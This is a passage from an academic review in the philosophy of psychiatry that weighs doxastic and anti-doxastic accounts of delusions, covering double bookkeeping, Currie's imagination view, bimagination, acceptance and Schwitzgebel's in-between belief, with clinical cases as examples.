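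Porcher's more radical conclusion does not show that delusions are not beliefs. Calling a delusion a belief leaves out everything that the brain is doing, but so does saying that Sydney thinks there is beer in the fridge. If this omission disqualified delusions, it would also disqualify her belief about the beer. Porcher may still be right that psychiatrists will not *explain* delusions by classifying them as beliefs, but few doxasticists need to claim that they will.

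### Lost motivation

Doxasticists usually reply to the argument from action by pointing out that a belief produces action only together with a motive. In *Affective dimensions of the phenomenon of double bookkeeping in delusions* (2012), Bortolotti and the psychiatrist Matthew Broome proposed that people with delusions often fail to acquire or maintain the motivation to act on them. In *The Causal Role Argument against Doxasticism about Delusions* (2014), Miyazono and Bortolotti describe several ways this could happen. A patient with mixed feelings about a delusion may have incompatible goals and so form no intention. He may form a goal and then lose track of it, or his conviction may fluctuate too much for the goal to last. Even a stable goal may not move him, because schizophrenia often dulls the emotions or because he doubts he could achieve it.

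Bortolotti (2010), in *Delusions and Action*, suggests that some people stop acting on a delusion to avoid other people's disbelief or abuse. She also cites Broome's point that a delusion may be too bizarre to suggest any action, as when someone believes there is a nuclear reactor in their belly.

Lost motivation is a plausible explanation for patients who do very little about anything, but direct evidence is harder to find. If lost motivation stops patients from acting on their delusions, those with the most severe negative symptoms should act on them least. Yet in the 2007 study of 100 patients with persecutory delusions, safety behaviours were not associated with negative symptoms. Fear may be strong enough to overcome apathy. If so, lost motivation would explain inaction better for other kinds of delusion than for persecutory ones.

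Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, accepts doxasticism but raises a further problem for this reply. Lost motivation can explain why a patient fails to act on a delusion, but not why he acts against it. Miyazono and Bortolotti had suggested that it could explain both. But the man who feared the CIA had enough motivation to leave the ward, find the kiosk and buy an ice cream. With less motivation he would have stayed in bed, which would have been consistent with his delusion.

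Bortolotti could answer that a person can lose some motivations and keep others. Perhaps the man no longer minded dying, or could not feel fear, but still liked ice cream. Going out would then make sense even if he believed the killers were there. This is possible, but he would then have been careless about other dangers too. If he looked both ways before crossing the road, he still cared about staying alive, and the explanation fails.

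A former psychiatric orderly who commented on Bortolotti's post remembered a similar case. A priest on the ward kept calling him the devil and saying he ought to avoid him, but seemed to like talking to him. The orderly wondered whether this was weakness of will. People sometimes seek out company they think is bad for them, so the priest may have believed what he said. Weakness of will is a harder explanation to apply to the trip to the kiosk, because few people are tempted enough by ice cream to risk being shot.

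### Dutta's explicit and implicit beliefs

Dutta's own explanation is that the man had two contradictory beliefs. He distinguishes explicit beliefs, which a person is disposed to endorse and defend in argument, from implicit beliefs, which a person is disposed to treat as true when acting without reflection. A zoo visitor may sincerely say that the glass makes the tiger harmless and still fear the tiger. According to Dutta, she explicitly believes that she is safe but implicitly believes that she is in danger. He calls explicit and implicit belief two compartments, by which he means two ways a belief can function, and he makes no claim about the brain.

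A delusion can be present in both compartments, in one or in neither. For the man at the hospital, the possibilities are these:

| Explicit belief | Implicit belief | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Killers are outside | Killers are outside | He warns people about them and stays indoors |
| Killers are outside | No killers are outside | He warns people about them but goes out for ice cream |
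| No killers are outside | Killers are outside | He says it is safe but is afraid to go out |
| No killers are outside | No killers are outside | He says it is safe and goes out |

The second row is double bookkeeping. The third may occur early in schizophrenia, but it also describes people with everyday phobias and biases, such as a professor who argues sincerely that women are as able as men but marks women's essays more harshly. The fourth describes a patient who has recovered, or someone who never had the delusion. Unlike the appeal to motivation, Dutta's account explains why a patient would act *against* a delusion, since he has another belief that gives him a reason to do so.

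However, buying an ice cream involves more deliberation than flinching at a tiger. The man had to decide to go, and he had plenty of time to remember the killers. If explicit beliefs help guide decisions of this kind, his belief about the killers should have stopped him. If they guide only what a person says and how he argues, an anti-doxasticist can reply that a state with so small a role is not a belief. Dutta needs to say more about deliberate action, which falls between argument and unreflective behaviour.

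Dutta's account also seems to get sensitivity to evidence backwards in double bookkeeping. He holds that explicit beliefs are more sensitive to evidence, and implicit ones to emotion and other influences. This works well for the zoo visitor, but in double bookkeeping the delusion is explicit and the sensible belief is implicit, so the belief that should respond better to evidence is the one that resists it. Dutta does allow that beliefs can pass from one compartment to the other, and that an explicit belief can also rest on emotional or practical motives. But then the motives explain the resistance, and the compartments add little to the explanation.

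The interviews also raise a difficulty for Dutta's theory, because the patient who kept the two worlds apart described both openly, rather than stating one view and acting on the opposite one. Dutta could say that this patient's beliefs concern different worlds and so do not conflict, but then the compartments would have no contradiction to explain. He also objects that theories of multiple realities need to explain what makes a patient move from one reality to another. His own theory needs to explain what moves a delusion into the explicit compartment and what removes it on recovery, and he leaves both questions to later work.

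### Delusions outside schizophrenia

Parnas and colleagues restrict double bookkeeping to schizophrenia and related disorders, and say that patients hardly ever act on the delusions typical of schizophrenia. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys of acting on delusions, though most of those surveys recruited people in hospital. Parnas and colleagues say that double bookkeeping is clearest in patients who are stable or at the beginning of their illness, and that acutely psychotic patients may confuse the two realities and act on their delusions.

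To show how delusional disorder differs from schizophrenia, they compare two people who thought that their tap water was toxic. A 50-year-old woman with delusional disorder complained to her doctor and the authorities, and when inspectors found nothing wrong, she concluded that the doctor, the technicians and the mayor were conspiring. A patient with schizophrenia contacted nobody, but stored his water in containers in the fresh air before he drank it. He also acted on his delusion, and storing the water might seem sensible to someone who thought that air would purify it. The comparison shows that the woman cared more about convincing other people, but not that she held her belief more strongly.

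Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026), in *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, looked for double bookkeeping and other features of schizophrenic delusions in the case reports of six psychiatrists who shaped the concept of delusional disorder, and rarely found any. The patients had what the review calls a single-world orientation, meaning that they looked for proof in the shared world and tried to make their delusions consistent with everything else they believed about it. This fits the other evidence on elaborated delusions, but the old cases are a weak test because the six psychiatrists already regarded delusional disorder as distinct from schizophrenia and presumably chose cases that illustrated the difference.

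Miyazono and Bortolotti quote Stone and Young's 1997 observation that many Capgras patients state the delusion firmly but do not act as one would expect, and that this may be typical of delusions after brain injury. They also mention a man who thought that a double had replaced his wife and treated the double very gently. The doxasticist has less evidence for explaining such cases by impaired motivation, because the best evidence of that impairment comes from schizophrenia. The anti-doxasticist cannot assume that these patients live in two realities, because the Copenhagen researchers excluded people with organic brain disorders. Their interviews therefore do not show whether a man like this has any sense of a second world or simply says one thing and does another.

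## Delusions as imaginings mistaken for beliefs

The man who treated his wife's supposed double very gently may never have believed that she was a double. Between 2000 and 2002, the philosopher Gregory Currie and his co-authors Jon Jureidini and Ian Ravenscroft argued that patients like him only imagine that an impostor has replaced their wife and mistake this imagining for a belief. On this view, that mistake is why they report the delusion sincerely.

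### The account in two steps

Currie's account attributes two states to such a man:

1. He imagines that an impostor has replaced his wife.
2. He believes that he believes that an impostor has replaced his wife.

The imagining is a first-order state, because it is about the world outside his mind, while the belief is a second-order state, because it is about another of his mental states. So the man's false belief is about his own mind, and he may believe the same things about his wife as everyone else does. He isn't lying or pretending when he tells his doctor that his wife is an impostor, because he mistakenly thinks he believes it.

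In *Beyond Believing Badly*, Wilkinson (2013) separates Currie's negative claim, that delusions are not beliefs, from his positive claim, that they are misidentified imaginings. Most of the objections below are to the positive claim, so even if they succeed, delusions might still be some other kind of non-belief.

Imagining *that* something is so need not involve a mental picture. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, calls such states cognitive imaginings. They have the same kind of content as beliefs, and people draw inferences from them, as when a reader works out who the murderer must be from a novel's clues. They can also cause emotion. Imagining that a friend has had a serious accident may well upset someone, whereas supposing it for the sake of argument need not. Currie explains the similarities by treating imagination as a capacity to re-create other mental states without their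 usual causes or connection with action.

A reader who imagines that Napoleon won at Waterloo needs no evidence for it, and she keeps her belief that he lost, though it stays in the background while she reads. Nor does she usually act on what she imagines. Currie and Jureidini thought that imaginings were well suited to be delusional thoughts because they naturally "co-exist with the beliefs they contradict" and withstand appeals to evidence. If they are right, the fact that the patient is imagining explains why his delusion is badly integrated with his beliefs, resists evidence and has little effect on what he does.

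To explain why anyone would mistake an imagining for a belief, Currie (2000), in *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations*, drew on the psychologist Chris Frith's theory that a loss of the sense of agency is central to schizophrenia. People normally have some sense that they are producing their own imaginings. Without it, they might take a mental image for something they saw, which would be a hallucination, or an imagined claim for something they had found out, which would be a delusion. In Capgras delusion, the missing warmth at the sight of a spouse might prompt the patient to imagine that the spouse is an impostor, and he would not notice his own part in producing the idea.

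### Friendliness to the supposed impostor

Currie's account works best for patients who get on well with the supposed impostor. When a couple pretend to be strangers meeting in a hotel bar, the husband can flirt with his wife while imagining that he has never seen her before. He doesn't wonder where his wife is, because he knows that she is sitting there. On this account, a Capgras patient who is gentle or even flirtatious with the supposed impostor is in much the same position, except that he doesn't realise he is imagining. The account treats the man who took his wife for a former colleague but was willing to go home with her in the same way. It says he believed that she was his wife and acted on that belief.

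Dutta would say that this man had two contradictory beliefs about his wife, one explicit and one implicit. Currie needs only one, the belief that guides the man's behaviour, so Currie doesn't have to explain why someone making a deliberate decision would ignore what he explicitly believes.

Friendliness alone is weak evidence for Currie's view, though. A man could believe that a double had replaced his wife and still enjoy her company. He might be friendly as a precaution, as some patients with persecutory delusions are towards people they suspect. His lack of concern for his real wife is better evidence. If he believed she had vanished, he would normally want to know what had happened to her, unless he didn't care about her or the illness had left him indifferent to everything. The husband in the hotel bar doesn't worry about what has happened to his wife, because she isn't missing.

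### Patients who act on the delusion

Many patients act on their delusions, whereas people seldom act on what they imagine. According to Wilkinson, 18% of Capgras cases involve violence against the supposed impostor. Published cases probably over-represent violence, so the true rate may be lower. But a man who attacks his wife because he takes her for an impostor does not seem to be imagining things in the way the husband in the hotel bar is.

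Currie claims only that delusions do not *fully* guide action, so he can allow for some behaviour that fits them. Philip Gerrans, a philosopher who defends a related view, goes further and argues that people often act on what they imagine. In a reply to the philosopher Neil Levy's post *Imagination and delusion*, he gives the example of a parent whose teenager is late home. She phones friends, paces the house and drives around the suburb. Gerrans thinks she doesn't really believe that anything has happened, but is acting out what she imagines to relieve her anxiety.

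However, the parent presumably believes that something *might* have happened, which is a good enough reason to phone. Gerrans's reply also undermines Currie's explanation of the friendly patients, which was that imaginings don't usually guide action. That explanation fails if imaginings can guide action as well as beliefs do. Levy similarly says that the imagination view gets much of its appeal from the ways delusions fail to function as beliefs.

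Currie would do better to restrict the account to some delusions. Perhaps the patients who attack the supposed impostor, or who move house to escape their enemies, believe their delusions, and only some of the others are imagining. Noordhof notes that many anti-doxasticists accept that some delusions are beliefs. Two patients could then say the same thing about their wives, one believing it and the other imagining it.

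### Why the patient cannot simply stop

People can usually stop imagining something when they want to, but they can't stop believing something at will. Wilkinson points out that nobody could make himself believe that another person was ten feet tall, even for a million pounds, though anyone could imagine it. Delusions seem more like beliefs in this respect, since patients who find them distressing can't end them just by deciding to.

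But not all imaginings are deliberate. Noordhof gives the example of someone who comes home late at night and spontaneously imagines a man lurking nearby. Noordhof still regards this as something the person does, and warns that the imagination account therefore gives patients potential control over their delusions. That may be so, but a patient could use this control only if he knew he was imagining. If he thinks he believes that his wife is an impostor, he won't try to stop imagining it. He will look at her to check, and the lack of warmth he feels may prompt the imagining again. Currie can therefore answer the objection if the patient really does mistake his imagining for a belief.

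### Bayne and Pacherie's critique

In 2005, Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defended doxasticism against Currie's account, which they called the metacognitive account (metacognition is thinking about one's own mental states). They argued that the account was untenable and tried to show how patients could believe delusions that they do not act on.

One of their objections is that if a patient cannot tell his imaginings from his beliefs, we would expect him to confuse them often. He might daydream about winning the lottery and then report that he was rich. Yet some patients have a single delusion and otherwise distinguish fact from fantasy well.

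Currie can reply that only the delusion comes with an abnormal experience. The man's thought that his wife is an impostor seems to fit the way she looks to him, whereas nothing seems to confirm a daydream about the lottery. He could therefore more easily overlook his own part in producing the thought about his wife. This may explain why the mistake is so selective, but Noordhof raises a further difficulty. People regularly form beliefs from experience, so if the thought seems to the man to come from how his wife looks, he might be expected simply to believe it, on poor grounds. It is unclear why overlooking his part in producing the thought would give him only a false belief about his own mind.

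The objection also affects which patients the account can cover. Frith's theory concerns schizophrenia, in which patients often have several delusions and may hear voices. Many of these patients could plausibly often fail to recognise their own imaginings. But some of the clearest cases of inaction are narrow delusions after brain injury, and there is less reason to think that these patients have lost their sense of agency. Currie's explanation of the mistake therefore fits schizophrenia better than the brain injury cases that provide many of his best examples. Patients with schizophrenia who keep double books are probably his best chance of finding both the mistake and the inaction.

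Bayne and Pacherie's own explanation of inaction relies on Schwitzgebel's dispositional theory of belief. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, illustrates the theory with someone planning a surprise party, who is disposed to say that the planning is going well but won't say so in front of the guest of honour. Bayne and Pacherie suggest that patients may likewise hold back because they know that doctors might commit them to a psychiatric hospital. When a patient has no such excuse, Bayne and Pacherie think that whether to attribute the belief depends on the context and on the interests of the person attributing it.

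Tumulty replies that an explanation of someone's inaction is not always an excuse. The party planner is still disposed to talk, and the guest's presence only stops the disposition from showing. By contrast, someone who took a vow of silence twenty years ago may no longer be disposed to state his beliefs. The vow would explain why he lost the disposition, but it doesn't show that he still has it. Likewise, a patient who lacks most of the dispositions that go with a belief does not have the belief, whatever explains their absence. Tumulty grants that fear of being committed would be an excuse, but only for part of what needs explaining. It could stop a man from calling the police about his wife's disappearance, but it would not make him feel calm about it.

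She also points out that on Schwitzgebel's theory, once someone has described all of a patient's dispositions, there is no further fact about whether he *really* believes the delusion, and people can use the word "belief" when it won't mislead their audience. The theory may show that it is sometimes convenient to say that patients believe their delusions, but this doesn't refute Currie. Bayne and Pacherie's defence of doxasticism is therefore less successful than their objection about selective mistakes. They also don't claim that every delusion is a belief. According to Noordhof, they allow that some may involve other states.

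### The mistaken second-order belief

Currie replaces a puzzling belief about the man's wife with a puzzling belief about the man's own mind. The man has plenty of evidence against this second-order belief, since he neither looks for his wife nor worries about her. If he keeps it anyway, he still has a belief that resists evidence, so Currie seems to have gained little by denying that the delusion is a belief.

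Currie can reply that hardly anyone challenges the second-order belief. Relatives and doctors argue with the man about whether the woman is his wife, not about whether he *thinks* she is. Most people also assume they know what they believe. The man with two families, who felt he was making his story up, may have begun to notice that he was imagining.

Noordhof has a stronger objection, which concerns contradictions that the patient notices. An example is the woman who said that her husband was dead and also that he was a patient in her hospital. On Currie's account, she might believe that he is dead and imagine that he is in the hospital, so her beliefs do not conflict. But she would *think* that she believed both, and this ought to bother her as much as a real conflict would. Currie can't say that she treats her husband's stay in hospital as make-believe, because she doesn't know that it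 is. He could say that something distracts her from the conflict, but a doxasticist could then use the same distraction to explain how she can believe both things.

The second-order belief may also have effects that the account needs it to lack. Currie accepted that a person who thinks he believes something is likely to end up believing it. Noordhof goes further, arguing that the second-order belief would itself do much of what the first-order belief does. A man who thought he believed that an impostor had replaced his wife should worry about her and wonder whether the impostor meant him harm. The account would then predict the behaviour whose absence it was meant to explain. Making the second-order belief unconscious would not help, because an unconscious belief could not explain why patients say that they believe their delusions.

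Levy adds that imaginings tend to turn into beliefs anyway. People who claim to channel spirits may start by pretending, and guides to channelling tell novices to stop asking whether they are producing the voices themselves. Levy also recounts the case of Paul Ingram, whose daughters accused him of abuse after "recovering" memories of it. He denied it at first, but he came to "remember" the abuse after his pastor encouraged him to imagine it, and even confessed to bizarre crimes in Satanic ceremonies.

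Levy also appeals to the theory that people automatically believe whatever they think of, and need further effort to reject it. Noordhof describes a 1993 experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone that seems to support this. Participants read statements about an offender, with false statements in red, and then proposed a prison sentence. Some participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. These distracted participants proposed 11 years on average if the false statements made the offender look worse, and 5 years if they made him look better. The others proposed 7 and 6 years respectively. So the distracted participants seem to have believed statements marked as false.

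Noordhof suggests instead that people trust what they read unless they notice a reason not to, and that the distracted participants were too busy to notice the colour. The experiment would then be evidence about trust in written statements, not about imagination. It also seems a poor model of Capgras delusion, since patients are not distracted in this way for most of the day. Ingram's case is better evidence for Levy's view, but it is only one case.

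Currie could answer that people are sometimes wrong about what they believe and neither correct the mistake nor come to hold the belief. Levy mentions self-deception and implicit attitudes as apparent exceptions. The professor who marks women's essays more harshly may be wrong when he says he believes that women are as able as men. That would be the kind of mistake Currie needs, but the professor's stated opinion affects how he argues and perhaps how he votes, so it may be a belief.

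Gerrans tries to explain why a delusion would remain an imagining. He thinks that delusions come from the brain's default network, which produces thoughts about oneself, and that a thought becomes a belief only after a system in the prefrontal cortex has tested it for consistency. In his view, a delusion takes up so much attention that too little is left for the test, so the patient neither believes the thought nor rejects it. But if healthy people easily come to believe what they imagine, as Levy argues, Gerrans must say that deluded patients are less prone to this error than everyone else. Levy allows that a deficit might protect people in this way, but it would be a surprising effect of the illness.

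### How a patient could recognise a belief

In *How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination*, Miyazono asks how patients come to classify their delusions as beliefs. On one theory, people learn what they believe by interpreting their own behaviour. A man can tell that he believes the library is closed because he does not go there, and that he only imagines being the world's best footballer because he only pretends to be. By the same method, a Capgras patient who neither calls the police nor looks for his wife should conclude that he only imagines she has been replaced. Tumulty says that on Currie's account the patient mistakes his imagining for a belief partly because it motivates him as a belief would. That can't be a reason for the mistake in patients whom the imagining does not motivate.

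Miyazono considers three possible solutions to this problem. First, people might interpret their behaviour only when they have no clear direct awareness of their own minds, but then we would need to explain what this awareness is. Second, they might also interpret their inner speech and mental images, but the sentence "my wife is an impostor" could run through a man's head whether he believed it or imagined it. Third, believing might feel different from imagining, and delusions might feel like beliefs.

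The idea that delusions feel like beliefs fits patients who say they are certain, but it creates a problem for Currie. Anyone who thinks this feeling is what makes a state a belief will conclude that delusions are beliefs. Clutton takes roughly this approach in *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, defining belief by how it feels instead of by how rational it is. Currie would have to say that the feeling is misleading. That is not far-fetched, since someone can wake from a dream still feeling sure that he is late for an exam he took years ago. An imagining might also feel like a discovery if the patient had no sense of producing it. Miyazono's question also arises for doxasticists, who have to explain how a patient who does not act on a belief knows that he has it.

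### Later versions and the cases that fit

In 2004, Stephens and Graham kept the idea that a delusion involves an attitude to one's own mental state, but no longer required that state to be an imagining. It could be a belief, an emotion, a hunch or even an empty speech act. It counts as a delusion if the person identifies with its content, clings to it against strong contrary considerations, and lacks insight into its nature and the harm of maintaining it. Noordhof tests this on someone who says that worms are eating his bones. Merely imagining this again and again need not be a problem. But if the thought distresses him and he insists on it however much it damages his reputation, the natural explanation is that he takes it to be true.

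Some cognitive scientists propose a more general version of Currie's idea. They suggest that healthy brains constantly produce hypotheses about how things might be but are not, and that in some cases of psychosis people cannot use these hypotheses correctly. On this view, too, something everyone imagines becomes a symptom when a person treats it as more than imaginary. Other philosophers argue that a state can be an imagining in form but still function as a belief. If they are right, Currie could show that a patient was imagining his delusion without showing that he did not believe it.

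Noordhof concludes that no anti-doxastic theory has succeeded so far, and that for now the doxasticist's combination of beliefs and excusing conditions explains more. But he thinks an imagination account could still be true of some patients if it explained their inaction more naturally than excusing conditions do and they still counted as deluded. Someone absorbed in an imaginative project that he takes very seriously might be such a patient.

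Persecutory delusions mostly fit the account badly, because patients take precautions against their enemies, sometimes for years. A circumscribed Capgras delusion fits much better, especially if the patient is fond of the supposed impostor, does not worry about his real wife, and cares enough about other things that apathy cannot explain his lack of worry. The fit would be better still if he showed the same doubts as the man with two families.

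Some of the Copenhagen patients who described a second world inside their own heads might also be imagining it. But a patient who compares that world to a film may not have mistaken her imagining for a belief, in which case only the first step of Currie's account would be true of her.

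## Attitudes that are partly belief

A patient who says that the nurses are poisoning her but eats the food they bring does not clearly believe what she says, because if she did, she would probably leave the food. She is not clearly imagining it either, because she says it in earnest and keeps saying it. Some philosophers therefore think that patients like her are in a state with only some of the features of belief. Andy Egan proposes a separate attitude that is part belief and part imagination. Keith Frankish and Richard Dub suggest that such patients follow a policy of treating the delusion as true. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks these patients are borderline believers, much as a man of five foot eleven is a borderline case of a tall man, and that there is no further attitude to find.

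### Bimagination

In 2009, Egan distinguished two ways to deny that a Capgras patient believes an impostor has replaced his wife. Perhaps he believes something more modest, such as that it is in some respects *as if* an impostor had replaced her. Or perhaps he has some other attitude to the claim, as on Currie's account, where he only imagines it. Egan prefers to change the attitude, but he thinks that imagination does not fit the patient either. He calls the attitude bimagination, and gives it part of the functional role of belief and part of that of imagination. (Neil Van Leeuwen likewise proposes a separate attitude for religious claims.)

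Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, explains that Egan came to this view because delusions respond poorly to evidence and are often circumscribed. A belief would usually have wider effects than a delusion does, and an imagining narrower ones, since people don't normally report what they imagine as fact or threaten anyone because of it.

Egan's argument depends on the idea that a functional role is a bundle of separate tendencies. Sydney's belief about the beer leads her to go to the fridge, supports inferences and responds to evidence, but a state could have some of these tendencies without the others. There could therefore be a range of states, from those that work almost entirely like beliefs to those that work almost entirely like imaginings, and delusions might fall in the middle.

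*Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* reports Egan's explanation of why such states, if they are possible, are not more common. Egan thinks that mixing the roles is bad for an organism, so most human states are clearly beliefs, imaginings or desires. An animal that felt afraid of a predator behind a bush but did not run away would not live long. This would also explain why ordinary language has no word for bimagination. Susanna Schellenberg argued in 2013 that healthy people have mixed states too. She thinks that when people become immersed in what they imagine, their states lie on a continuum between pure imagination and pure belief.

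The main worry is that Egan has only redescribed the facts. As Noordhof puts it, the new state is tailor-made for the patients who prompted it. Egan infers its role from their behaviour, and then cites that role to explain the behaviour. He does not say when a bimagining would interact with a person's beliefs, or how it would affect their emotions. Suppose that a car starts on warm mornings but not on cold ones. Calling it a "warm starter" would only repeat what its owner had noticed. If a mechanic tells her that it is an ordinary car with a weak battery, she learns that the headlights may be dim and what she needs to replace. Like the mechanic, the doxasticist offers an underlying cause: the patient has an ordinary belief, and some excusing condition stops it from having its usual effects. If the condition is fear of the police, for example, the patient should start acting on the delusion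 once the fear has gone.

Noordhof also cites Amy Kind's example of a full belief that can look like a partial one. A man whose partner has just died may hear a noise in the next room and think for a moment that she is home. His belief that she is dead is badly integrated because he hasn't yet absorbed the news, but nobody would say that he only bimagines her death.

Egan could answer the worry if delusions had a stable pattern of effects. If they regularly affected what people said and felt but not what they planned, a doctor who learned that a new patient bimagined something would know what to expect. However, the pattern seems to vary a lot. Some Capgras patients flirt with the supposed impostor and others attack her. It is hard to see how a single new attitude could explain both.

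The clinical philosophy blog post *bimagining, pimagining* (2016) raises a more radical objection by denying that belief and imagination are separate ingredients that could be mixed. On this view, imagining something just is doing something other than grasping reality, so only a being that can do one can do the other. Before someone has this distinction, their state is "a bit of a mush" rather than a blend of the two. But many delusional patients tell fact from fantasy well on other topics, and it is unclear why someone who has the distinction could not also have one state that falls between belief and imagination. The objection might be a good one if these patients had lost the distinction altogether.

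### Between perception and belief

Hohwy and Rajan, who compared delusions to the Müller-Lyer illusion, also place them between two familiar kinds of state, in this case perception and belief. Their reason, which Bortolotti quotes, is that perceiving and believing both involve inference and differ only in the time scale of what they represent and in how far they depend on the person's point of view. For example, seeing that a cup is to the left of a plate concerns this moment and this side of the table, whereas the belief that the cup belongs to Anna will still be true tomorrow and from the other side. A delusion could then result from faulty perceptual inference in someone who otherwise reasons normally.

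They add that some illusions stay contained. People watching a ventriloquist hear the dummy speak, but they don't come to believe that wood can talk. Similarly, some patients who take their own reflection for a stranger merely avoid mirrors. Bortolotti replies that others with the same delusion become very distressed about a stranger in the house. She would want to know whether illusions vary between people in the same way. She also points out that ordinary beliefs can stay contained, so this feature does not favour perception over belief.

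If perception and belief differ as little as Hohwy and Rajan say, comparing delusions to perceptions does little to undermine the view that delusions are beliefs. Their proposal is mainly about how delusions arise. Whether delusions are beliefs depends at least as much on the effects they have once the patient has them, which the proposals about acceptance and in-between belief address more fully.

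### Acceptance as a policy

Acceptance is a policy of treating a claim as true in reasoning or speech. A person may accept a claim without believing it. A defence lawyer, for example, may think her client is guilty but reason from the premise that he is innocent. She uses this premise to make real decisions, such as which witnesses to call, so she is not imagining that he is innocent.

Frankish explains acceptance by dividing the mind into two levels. The first consists of degrees of confidence and strengths of desire, which show mainly in unreflective behaviour. The second consists of conscious, all-or-nothing commitments to use certain claims as premises. Frankish counts such a commitment as a kind of belief if the person is committed to using the claim wherever it is relevant, and as acceptance without belief if the commitment covers only certain purposes, like the lawyer's. So a delusion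 could be either, depending on how widely the patient reasons from it.

In *Are Delusions Acceptances?*, Frankish (2014) asks whether anyone would guess patients' delusions if the patients didn't report them. An observer might see that a woman was withdrawn and neglecting herself, but would hardly guess that she thought she was dead. Most patients with Cotard delusion do not arrange their own funerals, although one early patient did. Frankish concludes that delusion is an attitude closely connected with language.

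This is a fair point about many Cotard patients, but a delusion can affect what people do even if an observer couldn't guess the delusion from their behaviour, as with the London patient who wore a green tie for protection. The point also fits persecutory delusions badly. If a man keeps moving house and puts a chain on every door, his neighbours may well guess that he thinks someone is after him.

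### What keeps an acceptance in place

A policy needs something to sustain it, as the lawyer's job sustains hers. For Frankish, first-level desires sustain the delusional policy, together with the patient's confidence that following it will turn out well. The patient may be unaware of both the desires and the confidence. Other desires limit the policy. A man may say that his wife is an impostor but not call the police, because he wants to stay in his home and on good terms with his family, and he could not do so if he reasoned from the delusion in every decision.

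Noordhof thinks this might work for people who deny that a stroke has paralysed them, since they have an obvious motive to treat themselves as healthy. It is much harder to find a motive for treating oneself as dead. Bortolotti describes one possible motive for *keeping* a delusion. Patients often build their delusions into the story they tell about their lives, so giving one up can threaten their sense of who they are and leave them anxious and depressed. But this could not explain why LU came to think she was dead.

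In *Delusions as Acceptances* (2014), Dub describes delusions as pathological acceptances that patients form because of pathological cognitive feelings. His account does not require patients to have a motive. Cognitive feelings include the feeling of familiarity and the sense that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. Dub thinks that when a man with Capgras delusion feels that his wife is unfamiliar, the feeling seems to the man like inner evidence that she is someone else.

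According to Noordhof, Dub thinks such feelings normally work as alarms. They make people reason for a while as if something were true, without revising everything else they believe. A woman who suddenly feels that someone is following her can walk faster straight away and work out later whether anyone was there. If the feeling never went away, she might treat the idea as true indefinitely, whatever she wanted.

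Noordhof has three objections to this account. First, Dub also applies it to phobias, and a fear of spiders can greatly affect what someone does, so Dub can't also argue that delusions' small effect on behaviour shows they are not beliefs. Second, many patients elaborate their delusions, which is the sort of wider revision that an alarm is supposed to avoid. Third, a feeling of unfamiliarity explains why a man would say that his wife *seems* strange, but not why he says that she *is* an impostor. The natural explanation is that the feeling makes him take the claim to be true, in which case he believes it.

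The third objection seems the strongest. Dub could point to an airline passenger who panics during turbulence and texts his family goodbye, although he knows the plane is safe. The passenger acts for a while as if the plane were about to crash, without taking this to be true. But if someone asked him, he would say he was being silly, whereas the Capgras patient insists he is right.

Dub also holds that a patient who comes to believe the content of a delusion is no longer deluded. This is odd, because such a patient seems to have fallen deeper into the delusion.

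### Whether delusions are voluntary enough

People can usually give up an acceptance when it no longer serves its purpose. A lawyer who treats her client as innocent in court can stop when she goes home. A Capgras patient cannot drop his delusion in this way, so it is doubtful that he is following a policy.

Frankish can reply that a person may follow a policy without having chosen it knowingly. People who bite their nails are doing it themselves, though many can't stop just by deciding to. Dub can say that the cognitive feeling keeps forcing the patient to accept the claim. Both replies make acceptance less voluntary, and so more like belief. If a patient can't give up a claim and reasons from it in most contexts, it is unclear what more believing it would require.

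The patient also doesn't see himself as following a policy. When a man calls the police about an impostor, he presumably thinks he is calling because there is an impostor in his house. Frankish would have to say that he is calling because he is confident, perhaps unconsciously, that reasoning from that premise will have good results. Noordhof finds this harder to understand than the belief it replaces, unless the patient mistakes his acceptance for a belief. Frankish would then need to explain that mistake, as Currie has to explain why patients mistake their imaginings for beliefs.

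Acceptance is more plausible for patients who have some distance from their delusions. Noordhof suggests that a patient might feel that the delusion conflicts with what he sees and hears from others, and so not take it to be true, but that the cognitive feeling might keep him from putting it aside. This seems to have been the case for the Copenhagen patient who felt that her frontal lobes were made of starlight but saw that this made no sense.

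Bortolotti doubts that the two levels are distinct enough to explain much. People can be aware of some of their first-level dispositions, and may never have deliberated about some of their acceptances. Frankish also allows that accepting a claim for long enough may produce a first-level belief in it, so a patient could pass from acceptance to belief with no clear moment of change. The distinction could still be useful, as the distinction between children and adults is, but the gradual change makes it hard to say whether a particular delusion is an acceptance or a first-level belief.

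### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel's *Mad Belief?* (2012) asks whether there could be a "mad" belief, one with none of the usual causes or effects of belief. He argues that this is impossible if a state must play the role of a belief in the person who has it. His own version of this view places no conditions on causes, so beliefs can arise "in any old weird way", but the person must fit the dispositional profile of a believer. If a patient fits it only in part, Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that the patient believes the delusion or that the patient does not.

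When a patient is a borderline believer, Schwitzgebel recommends describing what the patient tends to say, do and feel, instead of insisting on "believes" or "does not believe". Similarly, if someone asks whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, the best answer may be to give his height.

In-between belief is a borderline case of belief, not a separate attitude alongside belief and imagination. If the attitude were a paint colour that is neither clearly blue nor clearly green, Egan would introduce a new word for it, such as "teal", while Schwitzgebel would say that it is on the border between blue and green, and perhaps describe it in more detail.

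Schwitzgebel's examples mostly come from everyday life. Geraldine secretly sniffs her son's clothes for marijuana, but feels smug when a neighbour tearfully tells her about his own child's drug problem. She has some of the tendencies of a mother who believes her son smokes marijuana and some of a mother who believes he doesn't. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* takes the same view of people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but are disposed to act as if they were not. Dutta would credit such people with both beliefs, whereas Schwitzgebel would say they do not quite have either.

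### How partial belief differs from middling confidence

Being in between belief and disbelief is different from being unsure, though the two are easily confused. Philosophers often represent confidence as a number from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. A woman who has tossed a coin and not yet looked at it might have a confidence of 0.5 that it landed heads. She has all the tendencies of someone who is unsure, so she is not an in-between case. She says that she doesn't know, would accept an even bet on either side, and would not be surprised by either result.

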